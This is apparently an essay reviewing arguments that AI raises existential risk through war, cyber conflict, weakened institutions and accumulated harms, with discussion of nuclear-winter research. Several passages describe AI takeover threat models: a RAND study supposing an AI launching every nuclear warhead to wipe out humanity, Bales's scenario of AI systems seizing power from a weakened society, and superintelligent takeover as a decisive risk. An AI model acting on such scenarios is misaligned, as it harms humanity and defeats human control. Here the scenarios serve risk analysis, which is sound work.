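In 2022 Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen found persuasive reasons to think that cybersecurity favours attackers, but acknowledged that this was disputed. AI can help to design attacks for a particular target, and AI-based defences can be a weakness if an attacker tampers with their training data. They cite an experiment in which adding 8% faulty data to the training data of a system that recommends drug doses changed the doses for half the patients by more than 75%.

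There is now some evidence that states use AI for such work. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) summarizes a report by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Russian operators hand whole espionage and weapons workflows to AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own. This would let a small team attempt more intrusions. The report is less informative about how many succeed, or whether they reach the military networks that matter most to the dilemma.

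AI can help defenders too. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research suggesting that AI is well suited to monitoring networks and identifying intrusions because it can handle large amounts of data. A tool that finds software flaws could also help the software's owner fix them before an attacker uses them. The advantage might then go to whichever side acts faster. Defenders have to install fixes on every system that matters, because an attacker needs only one open flaw.

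However, better detection would not necessarily ease the cybersecurity dilemma. A state that discovers more intrusions has more reason to fear an attack, unless it can also tell what the intruders wanted. Faster repairs could also encourage intrusions, because a state that expects its rival to fix a vulnerability soon has a reason to break in now. Even if AI helped defenders more than attackers overall, it could still make a crisis between nuclear powers more dangerous.

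### How weaker institutions could raise the risk

Vold and Harris say very little about institutions. They include political discord from synthetic media in a list of possible misuses, and they mention that political disruption and failing states might follow a war with autonomous weapons. They don't argue that AI could weaken governments and so leave humanity less able to deal with other dangers.

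Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make that argument, starting with the AI systems that choose what people see on social media. Companies earn money from advertising, so they optimise these systems for attention, which tends to reward posts that make people angry. Users also see more of what they already agree with. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect this to increase political polarisation. In a democracy, voters who detest the other side may elect representatives who refuse to compromise, which makes it harder for the legislature to pass laws on pressing problems, including existential risks.

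A 2025 field experiment supports the first part of this chain. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then showed participants either more or fewer of these posts. Participants' ratings of their feelings towards the other party shifted by more than two points on a 100-point scale, towards hostility when they saw more of the posts and towards warmth when they saw fewer. The effect did not differ detectably between the parties.

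Two points is a small change, but ten days is a short time. Because the researchers controlled the ranking, the experiment is good evidence that the order of posts can affect hostility. It does not show how much hostility comes from X's own algorithm, and it did not measure whether politicians became less willing to compromise. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen themselves describe online filter bubbles as worsening echo chambers, a problem that existed before the internet. The study did not test the later steps, from hostile voters to blocked laws and from blocked laws to greater existential risk, though they remain plausible.

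Quarantines, masks and mass vaccination work only if many people cooperate, and people who distrust the authorities are less likely to do so. During the COVID-19 pandemic, false claims and conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely on social media. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen fear that the same thing could happen in a deadlier pandemic, where it would do far more damage. Even if AI had nothing to do with the origin of the disease, it would add to the risk by weakening the response. Here distrust makes the disaster worse, whereas in Vold and Harris's autonomous weapons scenario the fighting comes first and leads to political breakdown.

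An AI arms race could weaken the response to many dangers at once by taking up governments' attention and money. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen support this claim by analogy with COVID-19, when some writers warned that governments absorbed by the pandemic were neglecting climate change and nuclear proliferation. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also note that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. This shows how little states spend on preventing one serious risk, but an AI race can't explain the underfunding, which has other, older causes.

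They also think rivalry over AI could make international cooperation harder. The UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 fit this claim better. ABC News reports that seven countries had proposed negotiations on rules for such weapons, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. Activists accused military powers such as Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference decides by consensus, so one country can stop an agreement that most others want. States with ambitious weapons programmes had an obvious motive to block an agreement, but the consensus rule would have let them do so even without an AI race.

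Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw these connections in a diagram and tentatively conclude that relations between states deserve particular attention, because tension between states affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. They stress that this is speculative. They give no numerical estimates, and the number of arrows in the diagram doesn't measure how strong each effect is.

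They also say that they did not weigh AI's benefits against its harms. AI could help people devise and coordinate responses to existential risks, so their account does not show whether AI makes institutions weaker or stronger overall. The experiment on X illustrates this, since Piccardi and colleagues used a language model both to increase and to reduce people's hostility to their political opponents.

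## Does this count as existential risk, and how do other accounts treat it?

Vold and Harris call it an "open question" whether a war between competitors in an AI race would be an existential catastrophe, and they suggest that a nuclear war might be one. Experts give low odds to extinction from nuclear war, partly because the explosions are unlikely to reach everyone. Recent research on nuclear war and famine examines a slower route to extinction, in which survivors run short of what they need to live.

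### Could a nuclear war end humanity?

For people far from the explosions, the main danger would be nuclear winter. Soot from burning cities might block sunlight for years if it reached the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. Harvests would then fail in countries that took no part in the war. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues (2022) that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. It also cites Reisner and colleagues (2019), who predict less soot and milder effects.

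The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review of this research that the US Congress requested. The review committee traced the effects of nuclear war from the detonations to society and found that uncertainty grows at each step. Many older studies assumed a war with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than states now have. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout.

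Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers largely agree that a lot of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet substantially. They disagree about how much soot would get there, which depends partly on how much of a modern city would burn. University scientists tend to predict severe cooling, while scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to predict much less. Ross suspects that institutional interests affect the laboratories' judgement, because severe cooling would make a first strike self-defeating. The attacker's own harvests could fail even if the enemy never fired back. This possible bias is a reason to check the laboratories' assumptions closely, but not evidence about how high soot rises. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

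Even under the highest of these estimates, about 3 billion people would survive. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND describes a more extreme scenario in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team asked whether an AI could exterminate humanity if it tried, and supposed that it could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. They concluded that some people would probably still survive. Humans are too widely dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. A few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population.

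A war between two states would probably use fewer warheads than that, and neither side would be trying to kill everyone on Earth. The result is good evidence against extinction from a war that AI helped to start. But Vermeer's team considered only human extinction and did not estimate how likely survivors would be to rebuild a civilisation, which matters on broader definitions of existential risk.

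Food would be one of the survivors' first problems. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a disaster that suddenly ends all farming and finds that some countries might still feed their people with edible microbes and chemically synthesized food. Feeding the whole US population this way would take about 16% of the country's annual natural gas production, 6% of its electricity and factories costing $530 billion. If food stocks were low when the disaster came, there might not be time to build the factories. A country that had just lost its power stations and industrial cities would also struggle to build them, so the finding is more encouraging for countries outside the war.

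Extinction is therefore unlikely on current evidence, but there is much less evidence about permanent collapse. *Extinction of the human species* adds that nuclear war would leave the world much less able to deal with other threats. For example, survivors might be unable to divert an asteroid. The review still considers extinction very difficult to bring about, even through several disasters in combination.

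### AI as an existential risk factor

AI can add to existential risk even if most of the wars it might cause would not be existential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens the response to one, without being the catastrophe itself. The term describes Vold and Harris's arguments about conflict well, though they do not use it.

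The following example uses invented numbers. The chance of an existential nuclear war is the chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that such a war turns out to be existential:

$$P(\text{existential war}) = P(\text{war}) \times P(\text{existential} \mid \text{war})$$

Suppose the chance of nuclear war over some period is 10%, and 1% of such wars would be existential. The existential risk is then 0.1%. If AI raises the chance of war to 12%, the risk becomes 0.12%. Now suppose institutions also weaken, so that governments are worse at distributing food and keeping order after a war, and 2% of wars become existential. The risk rises to 0.24%.

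The extra wars alone would add 0.02 percentage points, and the weaker institutions alone would add 0.10. Together they add 0.14, more than the sum of their separate effects, because the weaker institutions also make the extra wars more dangerous.

All of these risks are small, but nuclear war would be terrible even if humanity recovered. If AI raised the chance of a nuclear war by two percentage points and the war killed 5 billion people, the expected death toll would rise by 100 million. The case for preventing such a war therefore doesn't depend on whether it would be existential.

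### Must AI be a necessary cause?

Vold and Harris are interested in AI as a *sine qua non*, a cause without which the catastrophe would not occur. If the chance of nuclear war in the same example is 10% without AI and 12% with it, then about ten of 100 such worlds would have a war without AI, and about twelve would have one with it. If AI prevents no wars, about ten of those twelve wars would have happened anyway, and only about two would have depended on AI.

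Someone who studied one of those twelve wars might never learn whether it was one of the two that would not have happened without AI. AI would have raised the risk by a fifth, but the odds would be five to one against that particular war having depended on it. If AI also prevented some wars, the calculation would change. For example, if it caused five and prevented three, there would still be twelve wars, but five of them would have depended on AI.

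Testing whether AI was necessary to a particular catastrophe will often miss a real contribution to the risk. But Vold and Harris ask about the *extent* to which AI plays this role, which allows a looser reading. On that reading, two wars in twelve is an answer to their question and is compatible with Ord's concept. The looser reading is also more useful to governments, which have to act before they know whether a war will happen.

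### Accidents, misuse and structure

Vold and Harris organise their chapter using Zwetsloot and Dafoe's division of AI risk into accident, misuse and structural risk. Accident risk comes from AI that behaves in unintended ways. The terms "accident" and "misuse" both draw attention to the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's decision. Structural risk arises earlier, when AI changes the incentives and environment in which people and states act.

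Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914. On one account of how the First World War began, Europe's train schedules interlocked so tightly that a state had to mobilize its whole army quickly or not at all. A government that wanted only to defend itself could not safely take a small precaution and wait. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but they may have helped turn a crisis into a huge war. Historians still debate how important the railways were, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

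Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. A more cautious general in 1914, for example, would still have faced the same timetables. The claim is more convincing for the years before a nuclear crisis, when one government's restraint would not stop its rivals from developing better ways to find submarines, than for the last moments of the crisis, when one leader's refusal to fire could prevent the war.

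AI can change the environment by threatening nuclear deterrents or worsening the cybersecurity dilemma, and the environment can also make AI more dangerous. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to their unit, and better engineering alone would not have removed these pressures.

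Armies face similar pressures. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said the US would probably adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and left it "at an operational disadvantage because they're operating at machine speed". An army in that position might accept a weapon it knew was unreliable.

Vold and Harris discuss autonomous weapons under misuse, but Work's reasoning does not fit well there. They say the scenarios in this part of their chapter mostly assume malicious intent. A government that uses drones for genocide has such intent, but one that buys them because its rival has them may only want to defend itself. Vold and Harris's worry that autonomous weapons will make war less costly is also about incentives. The label matters because the usual remedy for misuse is to keep a technology away from malicious people, which would not help when two governments arm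 themselves out of fear of each other.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests treating structure as a perspective on any risk rather than as a separate category. On this view, one event can have both malicious and structural causes, and it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The post describes a group of "non-AI" risks that AI partly causes, including a nuclear war that breaks out after AI has exposed a state's launch sites. Vold and Harris's arguments about deterrence belong in this group.

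*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) makes a stronger objection. In the comments, Krueger argues that talk of accidents leads people to think AI developers only need to be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes replied that newcomers still need to know whether anyone would have intended the catastrophe. The distinction is useful for that, but it is a poor guide to prevention when well-meaning people are under pressure to take risks.

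If the incentives are the problem, states have to change them together. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend shared norms and institutions but admit these are hard to create. States would have to agree on what the problem is and what to prohibit, and they would need ways to detect and punish violations. The United States and the Soviet Union managed this as rivals with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

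### Catastrophe without a decisive war

In the accounts so far, a war causes most of the damage. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead describes an *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. This differs from a *decisive* risk, which is the possibility of one sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

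In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars after the collapse has already begun.

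An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, so a local failure can quickly become global, as happened with COVID-19. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. The world recovered from the worst disruption of the pandemic, and Kasirzadeh's scenario does not show what would stop survivors from rebuilding over several centuries.

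The accumulative account is also closer to Ord's than the contrast with decisive risk suggests. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as saying that an existential catastrophe must be a single decisive event, but a risk factor can build up slowly beforehand. In the 2040 scenario, the propaganda and unemployment make an attack on the power grid much more dangerous. In the numerical example, they would mostly increase the chance that a disaster becomes existential.

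In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) makes a related argument that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will interact to make the total much worse than the sum of the individual harms, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to investigate.

The second step depends on society's capacity to respond. Inequality and unemployment could cause unrest that weakens the state, and disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong. Wealthy people might have little reason to act if they can protect themselves. Frequent emergencies could also exhaust governments and hospitals, much as COVID-19 left Britain's health system with little spare capacity at its peaks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a similar argument about weaker institutions, but Bales applies it to the harms that AI itself causes.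 Bales acknowledges that interactions between harms can also help, since a dramatic AI accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms.

Bales then describes three ways such a crisis could become existential. A few people or states could gain lasting control over everyone else. People could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer correct the results, or AI systems could seize power from a society too weak to stop them. Bales mentions nuclear war only in a note, as one of the other disasters to which a weakened society might be more vulnerable.

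| Account | What causes the catastrophe | Does it require advanced AI? | What remedy follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vold and Harris, on conflict | A war that people decide to fight, perhaps a nuclear one | No | Calm crises and keep nuclear deterrents secure |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Incentives that push even careful people to take risks | No | Shared norms and institutions |
| Kasirzadeh, on accumulative risk | Many harms that weaken society until a shock makes it collapse | No superintelligence, but very widespread and capable AI | Monitor many sectors and share warnings between them |
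| Bales | Interacting harms that leave power in very few hands or with AI | Yes, AI that equals or exceeds people at many tasks | Protect society's capacity to respond |

These remedies could conflict. A government that monitors many sectors for early signs of trouble might need the kind of surveillance that Kasirzadeh expects will destroy trust. A treaty on submarine tracking would do little about unemployment or propaganda, but it could still prevent a war that a weakened society would be less able to survive.

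### Is the category too broad?

If anything that makes a catastrophic war more likely is an existential risk factor, almost any powerful technology qualifies. Railways, radio and artificial fertilizer would all count, since they have helped states feed and command larger armies. Vold and Harris partly concede this when they say that many technologies can become weapons and that AI is no different.

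The best reply is that risk factors differ enormously in size. Calling AI a risk factor is not very informative until someone estimates how much it raises the risk, and how. In the example, a rise from 10% to 12% deserves attention, while a rise from 10% to 10.001% would not, although AI would be a risk factor in both cases. The label alone is therefore no reason for alarm, but the concept is useful for comparing dangers and choosing between remedies.

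This reply is harder to use for the accumulative account, which involves so many interacting parts that their effects may be impossible to predict. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and answers that complexity is a reason to monitor the system for critical thresholds and early signs of instability, but leaves setting those thresholds to later work. Until they are set, a regulator could not tell a society near collapse from one with many serious but manageable problems.

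### Could AI lower the risk overall?

AI might prevent more wars than it causes. Researchers at RAND describe six ways it could lead to a major war but conclude that it probably won't. Bales focuses on how things could go badly wrong and deliberately leaves aside most of AI's possible benefits, such as helping defenders of computer networks more than attackers. That is a reasonable way to study a danger, but it cannot show whether AI makes the world safer overall.

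The chance of nuclear war and the existential risk from it could move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better warning systems reduce the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 9%, but weaker institutions raise the share of these wars that are existential from 1% to 2%. The existential risk rises from 0.1% to 0.18%. If AI instead raises the chance of war to 12% but helps countries produce emergency food, so that only 0.5% of wars are existential, the risk falls to 0.06%. Estimating the net effect would require both the chance of war and the share of wars that are existential, and nobody has a reliable value for either.

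The net effect matters most to someone deciding whether to develop AI at all. Governments can often make narrower choices, such as using AI to catch false alarms while agreeing not to follow each other's missile submarines. The same methods of analysing sensor data might serve both purposes, so a ban on the software would also prevent governments from using it to catch false alarms. They would do better to agree on limits to what navies do at sea, where the other side has some chance of noticing a violation.
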